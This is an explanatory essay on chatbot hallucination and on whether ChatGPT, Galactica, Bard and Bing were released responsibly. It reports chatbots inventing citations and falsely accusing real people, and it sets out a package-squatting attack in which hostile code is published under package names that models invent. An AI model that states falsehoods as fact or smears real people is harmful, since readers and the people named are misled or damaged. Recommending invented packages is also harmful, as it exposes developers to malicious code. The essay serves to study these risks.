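Black's prediction was largely right. Scientists have cited papers that do not exist, despite years of warnings about hallucination. Many of the fake references also credit real researchers, as Galactica's did. Zhao and colleagues found that the identifiable scientists named in hallucinated references had published 69 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references.

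The research search engine Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dentistry paper had cited his work. He did not recognize the reference. It resembled a preprint of his from 2021, but it listed the journal as *Nature* and gave an identification number that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author said a language model had suggested the citation and it had slipped in during drafting. The journal that published the dentistry paper corrected the citation in March 2026.

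There is also some evidence for the copying that Black predicted. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Authors may have copied these from one another, or models may have invented the same title more than once. Either way, a researcher who finds such a title there may conclude that the paper exists.

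Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica, later argued that the damage people predicted for scientific publishing had not happened. The 2023 figures supported him, since Topaz's audit found a fake reference in only one biomedical paper in 2,828. By early 2026 that rate was ten times higher, and editors were rejecting papers because of fake references. If his claim means that publishing has come to no harm, it no longer holds.

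The evidence so far gives little support to the fear that hallucinations would ruin scientific publishing. Most papers contain no known fabricated references, and none of these studies shows that such references have led a field to a false conclusion. The dentistry paper's co-author said the bad citation had not affected its findings. The harm so far has mainly been time spent checking, misdirected credit and some loss of trust. Rates of fabricated references for 2026 could still turn out lower, as they seem to have in the courts, because many papers published early in the year were probably written with 2025 models.

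### Falsehoods that return as sources

Bixonimania, a disease invented by Osmanovic Thunström, shows how a false source can spread. In the spring of 2024, her team at the University of Gothenburg posted a blog article and two fake papers about it. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and dark eyelids in people who looked at screens too much. The jokes in the papers hinted that the disease was fake, and so did its name, since "-mania" is an ending used in psychiatry rather than eye medicine.

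Some chatbots suggested the disease to users who listed the symptoms. Three researchers were also fooled, and cited one of the fake papers in a study of dark circles around the eyes. The peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published the study, then retracted it in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, several chatbots began giving correct answers.

Chatbots are easier to deceive about a disease with no other sources, because no reliable page contradicts the fake ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often they repeat false claims about well-covered subjects. Although people wrote these fake papers, a chatbot that can repeat a deliberate hoax can also repeat something another chatbot made up.

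Software developers face a more practical version of this risk. Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download by name from public collections. In a study presented at a security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues used 16 language models to write 576,000 code samples. Of the roughly 2.2 million packages the models named, 19.7 percent did not exist. The average was about 5 percent for commercial models and 22 percent for openly available ones.

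An attacker can register one of the invented names and fill the package with malicious code, so that the next developer who follows the model's advice installs it. The attack works only if the model invents the same name again. The researchers took prompts that had produced a fake package and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of the fake names appeared every time. The study did not measure how many developers had fallen victim to such attacks.

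A ruling that penalizes a lawyer for citing a fake case often names the case, so even a correction can spread the invented name into genuine legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these fake cases. A clear label protects a lawyer who uses the database, but not a language model trained on the ruling's text without the label.

### Are the fears overstated?

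In 2023 the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already contains far more misinformation than people read, and that a small minority who seek it out do much of the reading, so producing more would have little effect if demand stayed the same. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, since propagandists could already produce convincing fakes. Nor did they expect messages tailored to each reader to be much more persuasive.

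Later evidence mostly supports them on politics. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. The figure is Meta's own, and fact-checkers review only part of what people post, but it is far lower than many had predicted. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment on political research and NPR's 2026 test of foreign propaganda were also reassuring.

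The argument from demand is weaker for courts and journals. Readers of political misinformation often choose it because it suits their views, but the lawyers in *Mata* wanted real cases, and authors who ask a chatbot for references usually want real papers. They use fakes because they can't easily tell the difference, so a larger supply of fakes can do harm even when nobody wants them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier were also mainly concerned with what the public believes. False output can waste people's time even if it deceives nobody. Stack Overflow's volunteers had to read the answers they rejected, and Johnston has to investigate suspicious references by hand before she rejects a paper.

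## Was it responsible to release systems known to state falsehoods?

Critics argued that developers could foresee the harm, promoted chatbots for uses that require accuracy, and left much of the testing to the public. They also objected that the people who now check references and screen programming answers had no say in when companies released the chatbots. Some added that the errors are inherent in the technology, so public use could never fix them. The developers replied that they and everyone else would learn to handle such systems only by using them.

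### Warnings before ChatGPT

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known early warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. People assume that whoever wrote a fluent sentence means it and answers for its truth, but if a program wrote it, there may be no such person. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

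"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that teams hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the project has failed and work out what could have caused it. A pre-mortem for Galactica would almost certainly have identified invented papers as a risk, since suggesting citations was one of the model's main functions. Still, much of the paper is about other problems with large models, such as bias, energy use and expense, so people who cite it as a forecast of hallucination give it a little too much credit.

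*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues, lists false information among the risks that people had already observed, and explains why better training text would not remove it. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Kalai and colleagues later published a proof based on much the same idea. Weidinger and colleagues also expected that larger models would not fully solve the problem.

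Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Suppose people act on 10 of every 1,000 answers from the worse model and 900 of every 1,000 from the better one. They will act on 5 false answers and 5 true ones from the worse model, and on 9 false answers and 891 true ones from the better model. Whether the better model should be on the market depends on how much damage the 9 false answers do. The researchers also asked what level of accuracy, if any, would make it safe and ethical to deploy a language model, and left the question open. When Google announced Bard, it promised answers that would meet "a high bar", but it did not say how many errors would be too many.

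Researchers at Google had proposed replacing lists of search results with a system that answers questions as an expert would. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, objected that a single composed answer sounds too authoritative and hides the range of sources behind it. One of their examples is an American looking for the number of a 24-hour nurse hotline, which depends on the caller's hospital or insurer. A list of results shows which organization each number belongs to, but a chatbot would probably give one number without that context. The Google researchers had themselves listed language models' tendency to make things up among a dozen problems to solve.

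Shah and Bender expected companies to release the systems anyway, and asked them at least to be open about the systems' limits, their sources and the commercial interests that shape the results. In MIT Technology Review (2022), eight months before ChatGPT's release, Bender said that the all-knowing computer of "Star Trek" was "not what we can provide and not what we need".

The critics were right that developers could foresee false answers, since both Meta and OpenAI warned of them at launch. It was much harder to foresee how much harm those answers would do. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, Gary Marcus predicted that language models would almost certainly bring a "tidal wave of misinformation". Evidence from elections since then suggests a much smaller effect than he predicted.

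### Warnings and invitations

On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote that people would soon have "helpful assistants that talk to you, answer questions, and give advice". About ten days later, he wrote that relying on ChatGPT for factual queries was "not such a good idea". VentureBeat reported both posts. The posts are consistent because the first was about future systems, but ChatGPT was already answering questions and giving advice to anyone who asked.

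In *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure*, Raicu criticized the layout of OpenAI's launch announcement. The list of limitations appeared below samples, a description of the method and several buttons inviting readers to try the chatbot. Raicu wondered whether people would have misused the chatbot less if the first paragraph had introduced a model "optimized for dialogue" but not for accuracy.

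OpenAI can fairly answer that it put false answers first on its list of limitations and called the release a research preview. Placing the warning higher on the page might not have helped much, since general warnings seem to have little effect on readers. The larger problem is that a blank text box encourages people to ask all kinds of questions, including ones the developer would rather they took elsewhere.

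The criticism fits Meta and Microsoft better, because both advertised their systems for the uses where their warnings about errors mattered most. Yann LeCun wrote on launch day that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", while Meta warned in the fine print on the Galactica website that the output might be unreliable. Microsoft showed Bing comparing financial reports and warned in its FAQ that Bing would sometimes misrepresent what it found.

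In 2023, Altman told an audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did. Lazzaro (2023), in *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem*, notes that the audience laughed. The remark was honest, but it also meant that the person best placed to judge the product thought its users trusted it too much.

### Testing on the public

An opinion piece in The Hill imagines a drug company that announces it will sell a drug with known safety problems because "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to solve them. The piece argues that nobody would accept this, because drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it for general use.

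The comparison between chatbots and drugs is useful but incomplete. A programmer can run code a chatbot writes to see whether it works, but a patient can't inspect a pill for side effects. Regulators also keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own testing. The comparison does support proceeding in the same order as drug companies, which begin with small groups of volunteers who know the risks and expand only if the results are good enough.

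ChatGPT's users were volunteers in a loose sense, since they received a free service, saw a warning, and could stop at any time. That defense of the release does not cover people who never used ChatGPT but could be harmed by its false statements about them. Developers had an example of this kind of harm before ChatGPT came out, because Meta's BlenderBot 3 had falsely called a former member of the European Parliament a terrorist in 2022.

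The release also burdened teachers. Raicu argues that OpenAI must have known that students would hand in ChatGPT's writing as their own, and could have consulted teachers first or waited until it had a good way to detect such text. OpenAI released a detector two months later. In the company's tests on difficult English texts, it identified 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. At those rates, if AI wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 essays, the detector would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 that students had written themselves.

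Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that what benefits a user may harm others. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which can help the people who produce content but damage the wider supply of information.

### The case for early release

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases imperfect systems early and improves them from use. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. It says it therefore releases new systems gradually, to a steadily broadening group of people.

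OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the first part of this. When it began giving developers access to the model in 2020, it prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them in ways it hadn't expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products. It had also limited the length of generated texts because it expected propagandists to write long articles, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations.

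OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT stated falsehoods, so it did not need millions of users to discover this. But it could not learn in a laboratory how people would respond to those falsehoods. Few testers would have predicted that lawyers would ask ChatGPT for copies of court decisions it had invented and then submit them to a judge.

OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adjust to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that a gradual transition lets people decide what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that the balance between the benefits and risks of release could shift as systems became more powerful, in which case it would significantly change its plans.

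This argument has some force. If people trust more accurate systems more, it is better for them to learn about hallucination from a clumsy chatbot than from one whose rare errors look like everything else it writes. But people have been slow to learn, and lawyers kept filing invented citations for years after the fines in *Mata v. Avianca*. A long run of good answers can also persuade people to stop checking.

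OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the release of ChatGPT as a "Rorschach test". People who expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. This may describe one debate about AGI, but it leaves out most of the criticism discussed here. Bender, Raicu and Michael Black were worried about the false text that systems were already producing, and their objections do not depend on how AGI arrives.

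### Uses that can tolerate errors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took a position between the two sides in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, written about a week after the release. They thought it was a bad idea to use ChatGPT for education or health questions, because its answers were always convincing and users couldn't tell when they were wrong. But they expected language models to be extremely useful in three situations: when the user can easily check the answer, as when a programmer asks for help finding a bug; when truth doesn't matter, as in fiction; and when the training text itself contains a source of truth, as it does for translation, because many web pages exist in more than one language.

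The value of an answer that needs checking depends on how long the check takes. If a correct answer saves v minutes, the model is right with probability q, and checking takes c minutes, the average gain from asking and then checking is:

gain = qv − c

Suppose a chatbot correctly identifies a bug 60 percent of the time, each correct answer saves a programmer ten minutes, and trying a suggestion takes one minute. The programmer gains five minutes per suggestion on average. Now suppose a real medical reference also saves ten minutes, but checking whether a reference is real takes five. In the test by Gravel and colleagues, only 31 percent of ChatGPT's references were real, so a doctor who checked each one would lose about two minutes per reference on average. A user who skips the check saves time at first, but may have problems later if the reference is fake.

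Even code is not always easy to check, because running a program shows whether it works but not whether an attacker can break into it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which Copilot, a programming assistant, produced insecure code 40 percent of the time. The wrong answers posted to Stack Overflow show that someone other than the user may have to do the checking.

Their advice has held up better than their forecast. They thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, but ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year. They were right to doubt that misinformation would soon overwhelm the web. The main weakness of their position as a defense of OpenAI is that the company released one chatbot for all purposes, so people used the same product for help with a poem and for a diagnosis.

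### Is the problem fixable?

Bender told the Associated Press in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable" because it is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Altman expected the problem to improve.

Altman was right about the error rates. In 2023, Wikipedia did not support about 42 percent of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. In OpenAI's own test two years later, GPT-5 thinking got about 4 percent of such claims wrong without web search and 1 percent with it. The two tests judged claims differently, but that can't explain most of the drop. The theory of pretraining errors doesn't rule out a cure either, since post-training can teach a model to abstain. Shah and Bender had also called it a "category error" to expect language models to do arithmetic, and language models now do advanced mathematics.

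Bender's point about uses is harder to dismiss. A model that invents one reference in a hundred is still a poor tool for someone who relies on its references without checking them. But this does not make release irresponsible in itself. Weather forecasts are also bound to be wrong sometimes, but people find them useful because forecasters give a probability of rain, whereas the early chatbots stated guesses and facts in the same tone.

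### Did public use make the models more accurate?

Error rates fell after the release, but not necessarily because of it. OpenAI says that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. It says GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and in its technical report it gave the gain as 19 percentage points. If both figures describe the same test, accuracy rose from about 48 percent to about 67 percent.

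User reports probably helped improve GPT-4, but it's impossible to say how much. OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work after GPT-4 finished training, so the training must have ended at least two months before ChatGPT's release. The reports could therefore have affected only the later adjustments. GPT-4 was also more capable to begin with. To isolate the effect of the reports, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-4 with a version adjusted without them, and its announcement includes no such comparison.

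Whether closed testing would have worked as well as public release depends mainly on how rare the errors were. If testers hold 10,000 conversations, an error that appears in one conversation in 1,000 will turn up about ten times, and the chance of missing it is less than one in 20,000. An error that appears in one conversation in a million has only about a 1 percent chance of turning up in the same test, but it will appear about 100 times a week if 100 million people each hold one conversation a week.

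Hallucination was common enough that a few dozen expert testers could, in an afternoon, have caught invented references like those Kubacka found, or wrong figures like those in Microsoft's demonstration. Public use is better at revealing rare errors, such as a false accusation against a particular person. But it often reveals them only after someone has believed them, as happened when Wolf River Electric's customers canceled.

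In its argument, OpenAI also tends to equate real use with public release. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both began as private betas, in which a small number of people used the model for their own work, and OpenAI wrote in 2022 that starting this way let it learn as much as possible at small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. After this use revealed failures that tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company rightly concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but this deployment did not involve the public.

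One clear advantage of public use is that it shows what people ask. OpenAI now tests new models on conversations in which users reported an error, and hired testers would have struggled to invent realistic ones. This is a good reason to let ordinary people use a system at some point, but not necessarily to let millions of people use it in the first week.

### Why Galactica failed and ChatGPT did not

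LeCun thought the critics had applied a double standard. He complained that Galactica had met a "torrent of vitriol" while ChatGPT, which "makes sh*t up just as often", had met none (Analytics India Magazine, *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs*). A year later, he said people had treated ChatGPT like the "second coming of the messiah" (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*).

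He gave a fuller account in the comments on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*. Galactica was a research project, he wrote, and people should have seen it as a "super predictive keyboard" for scientists. He said that some critics were hostile to anything connected with Meta, and that most had never tried the model. He also objected to people who asked it about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then called it a danger to society. He compared their reasoning to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

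Gelman replied that Meta had put the model online so that people could look for weaknesses, and that such requests were a legitimate way to find them. That seems right. The knife comparison also applies only to people who set out to get something harmful, and Black did not.

LeCun's complaint about the unequal treatment of Galactica and ChatGPT is partly justified. No one seems to have shown that ChatGPT hallucinated less at launch than Galactica did, and Marcus wrote that ChatGPT was more or less as capable of producing nonsense. But ChatGPT was criticized too. Stack Overflow banned its answers within days of its release, and by mid-December commentators had called it a "world-class bull**** artist".

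Meta's claims for Galactica explain more of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor called the model an ill-conceived idea, arguing that accuracy is the whole point of science. ChatGPT could also entertain people, for example by explaining in biblical verse how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. Galactica had few such uses, and the scientists it was meant for were unusually able to spot its errors.

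Post-training also led ChatGPT to decline many inappropriate requests, so people who tried to get it to praise antisemitism would have had less to post on social media. Much of the anger at Galactica was about offensive output as well as false output, though declining such requests did not affect whether ChatGPT's references were real.

The two teams also responded differently to criticism. LeCun wrote that Galactica's small team, not Meta's management or publicists, decided to take the demonstration down because the reaction had left them distraught. OpenAI was criticized too, but it also had more users than its computers could handle. ChatGPT's survival therefore shows that people found it useful and that OpenAI was willing to keep it online.

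### What else could the developers have done?

OpenAI had itself tried a slower approach with GPT-2, called staged release, in which a developer opens a system in steps and runs checks between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the first. Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research groups, which studied questions such as how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation.

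OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse. It also hoped the delay would give people time to become a little more suspicious of what they read. The company worried about deliberate misuse, such as fake news and impersonation, so its checks would have revealed little about honest users who believed false answers. A staged release of ChatGPT would have needed different checks, such as whether testers noticed when it was wrong.

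OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who helped run the release and later left the company, disagreed. He said the approach was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, OpenAI could have followed iterative deployment without opening ChatGPT to everyone on the first day.

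Offering a free chatbot to everyone at once is hard to reconcile with a policy of releasing systems to "a steadily broadening group". The company could reply that ChatGPT was a late step in a gradual release, since developers had been using related models for more than two years. But most of those developers were building products and knew something about language models.

Staged release has its own difficulties. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later. A leak is less likely for a chatbot that stays on the company's own computers, where testers see only its answers. Time is a bigger problem. The same paper says that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Google gave Bard to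 selected testers before opening it to the public, and Microsoft began with a limited preview of Bing, but both planned to expand within weeks.

It also matters who chooses the testers and hears their complaints. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended independent audits during a staged release. It suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing theirs. Outside oversight would have helped with hallucination in particular, because developers already knew about the problem and needed someone else to judge whether it was too serious for a wider release.

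Closed testing alone would not have been enough to make that judgment. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and OpenAI released it with a warning that it was not fully reliable. Tests protect the public only if bad results can delay a launch. Andrew Ng supported Galactica's researchers, but he wrote in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* that he would have preferred Meta to assess the likely benefits and harms more thoroughly first.

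Another option was to offer chatbots for writing and programming but keep them out of search engines, where people go for facts. This would have answered Shah and Bender's main objection and avoided the errors in Google's and Microsoft's demonstrations. People would still have asked chatbots for facts, as they did with ChatGPT before it had access to the web. It would also have delayed the use of retrieval, which has since made chatbots more accurate and given users links to check.

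The best of these options for ChatGPT was probably a private beta of several months with a few thousand teachers, doctors, lawyers and programmers, followed by a wider release if independent auditors were satisfied. The testers would have encountered invented references in the first week and shown OpenAI how people in their professions dealt with them. They would have missed many rarer errors, and people who wanted help with a poem or some code would have had to wait. The main drawback for OpenAI would have been the risk that another company released a popular chatbot first.

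## Did competition bring the releases forward?

*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, staff learned that they would instead release a chatbot built on an older model, in two weeks. People with knowledge of the company said this was because some executives worried that a rival would release a popular chatbot before GPT-4 was out, and because they thought feedback on the older model would help improve the new one.

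Those accounts were anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment. Employees have since confirmed the schedule under their own names. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the team, describes canceled Thanksgiving plans and a two-week sprint. Most of the system already existed, according to the researcher Christina Kim, but its security was untested, so the team concentrated on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The team had also shared the chatbot with about 50 friends and relatives.

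Kim and her colleague Liam Fedus recall that some people wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished, especially after other companies' chatbots failed. The team had also discussed a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for releasing a general chatbot early. Altman also wanted an early release, and both men believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

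An article quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman hoped both to beat a competitor and to see how people would use ChatGPT. In an internal poll, most OpenAI staff guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, which is harder to reconcile with a desperate race for the market.

The two weeks probably mattered less for factual accuracy than they seem to, since GPT-4 still produced false statements after months of safety work. But the rush left no time for a long private beta.

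### What OpenAI's board knew

Altman did not tell the nonprofit board that oversaw OpenAI about ChatGPT's launch in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, then a board member, said in a public interview quoted by Fortune (2024). She and another former member, Shivon Zilis, gave similar accounts under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

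Reports differ on how Toner found out. Robertson and colleagues write that she saw screenshots on Twitter. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, an OpenAI employee asked another board member whether the board knew. Either way, the board found out late, and Altman has not publicly disputed that.

He has disputed its importance. In a reply quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he called ChatGPT a low-key release, pointed out that GPT-3.5 had been available for about eight months, and said he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus answers a similar defense by distinguishing the earlier tool for programmers from a consumer product.

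The evaluation of Toner's interview accepts her claim but doubts that it shows misconduct, because nobody has identified a rule or expectation that Altman broke. Zilis's later testimony shows that board members objected, but not that they had set such a rule. She was also close to Musk's side of the case, since she has four children with him and his lawyers called her as a witness. The court dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

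All this is weak evidence about competition. An executive might skip the board because he is in a hurry, or because he expects a small experiment to attract little notice. Toner's testimony about later releases is more informative about OpenAI's safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without its review. Altman told OpenAI's board that GPT-4 Turbo did not need that review.

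### Google's change of course

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT and chose not to give the public full access to them. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three anonymous sources in a New York Times investigation, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, which it later opened only as a limited demonstration.

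Google held back partly to protect its reputation. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Alphabet's chairman made a similar point in public after Bard's error about the Webb telescope. Fear of embarrassment gives a company less reason to be careful once holding back is also embarrassing.

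ChatGPT's success led competitors to bring their releases forward. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The Inquirer interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, some anonymously. One described internal memos in which Meta employees urged the company to approve AI products faster.

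The best evidence that the pressure at Google came from the top is a leaked recording of Jen Gennai, the director of its Responsible Innovation group. She describes a meeting between Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, and its research and safety executives. She recalls his message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line", though he also asked for their concerns. Reporters heard this recording but did not hear the meeting itself.

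In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Two anonymous sources told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said on the record that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. She mostly explained the change rather than denying it. Her reply implies that the review could affect how Google released Bard, but not whether it did.

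Bloomberg published more objections that April, drawing partly on leaked screenshots of an internal discussion. One employee who had tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. These comments show that Google had received specific warnings about dangerous falsehoods before the launch. We can't estimate from them how often Bard was wrong, since people who find nothing wrong have less reason to post.

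The objections had some effect. Google says it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and it opened the chatbot to only some users at first. Still, the timing suggests that competition brought the release forward. Google had held its chatbots back since 2020, announced Bard one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and opened it less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The recording and the "green lane" support this inference. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly rejected the idea that rivalry explained the company's actions. "Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", he wrote in May 2023, as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades*.

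### Microsoft's plans for Bing

Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT came out. According to Communications Today, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. His main target in search was Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said on the day of the Bing launch, as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*.

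Microsoft employees warned in internal documents in 2022 that a planned chatbot could "erode the factual foundation of modern society". According to a person with direct knowledge of the discussions, some later argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for the chatbot because the chatbot sometimes gave untrue details. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied publicly that experts across the company had worked on Bing, and that Microsoft had connected the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate.

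In an email seen by the Times, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. He sent the email in March 2023, after Microsoft had launched the new Bing, so it is evidence of a hasty attitude within the company but can't explain the launch date.

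Microsoft also reduced one of its largest ethics teams. It moved most of the members to other groups in October 2022, and the few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. After the launch, they recorded concerns that inaccurate answers could mislead users. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March, five weeks after the release. Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics, so Microsoft had not necessarily abandoned the work, but it was willing to lose people who had followed this product closely.

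### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held Claude back in 2022 because releasing it might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

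OpenAI's founders once had the same worry. Zilis testified that in the company's early years they often discussed how to avoid starting an arms race, California Insider reports.

Amodei's account makes his own company look good, but outsiders had described the decision similarly by October 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed it in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wanted to help governments judge whether companies and other countries mean what they say about AI. Anyone can promise to be careful, so they looked for costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it does not follow through.

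"Decoding Intentions" describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building facilities to test its models. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later, for example by agreeing to continuing inspections. Or it can pay reducible costs, which it may recover over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

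Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because a company that withholds a finished product loses customers and attention for as long as it waits. They wrote that Anthropic, by waiting until a competitor had released a similar product, showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". Their evidence for the corner-cutting included Google's "green lane".

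The paper was less favorable about OpenAI's signals. OpenAI had published a long safety document with GPT-4, which researchers received well, but the paper argued that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the document. The paper also acknowledged that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous preview and that customers were already using GPT-3.5, so in its account the company started a race largely by accident.

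The argument about OpenAI is stronger than the one about Anthropic. Withholding a chatbot could send a signal only to people who knew it existed, and few people outside the industry could have known in 2022 that Anthropic had one. Anthropic may also have delayed for ordinary reasons, such as a small staff or an unfinished product. Some observers have guessed that OpenAI had heard about Claude, in which case it may have released ChatGPT sooner as a result, but they offer no proof.

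#### The dispute over the paper

Toner was still on OpenAI's board when she praised its competitor in a paper. According to Futurism, Altman reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times saw, saying that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner confirmed in her testimony that he had raised the paper's content with her during the investigation.

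What happened next is less certain. Anonymous sources told several publications that Altman had tried to get Toner removed by misrepresenting board members' views to one another. The Decoder summarizes one account, from *The New Yorker*. Toner later publicly accused Altman of lying to the other board members. He said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

The board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days. In some accounts, the paper was a main cause. Toner has said that the press overplayed it, and that the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firing is therefore poor evidence that the board thought ChatGPT had been released too early.

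### Would others have released one anyway?

A company in a race can argue that waiting would achieve nothing, because a competitor would release a similar product. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a chatbot within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If one company decides to wait, the chance falls only to 59 percent. The date of the first release therefore depends on the least cautious company, even if the other four would wait longer.

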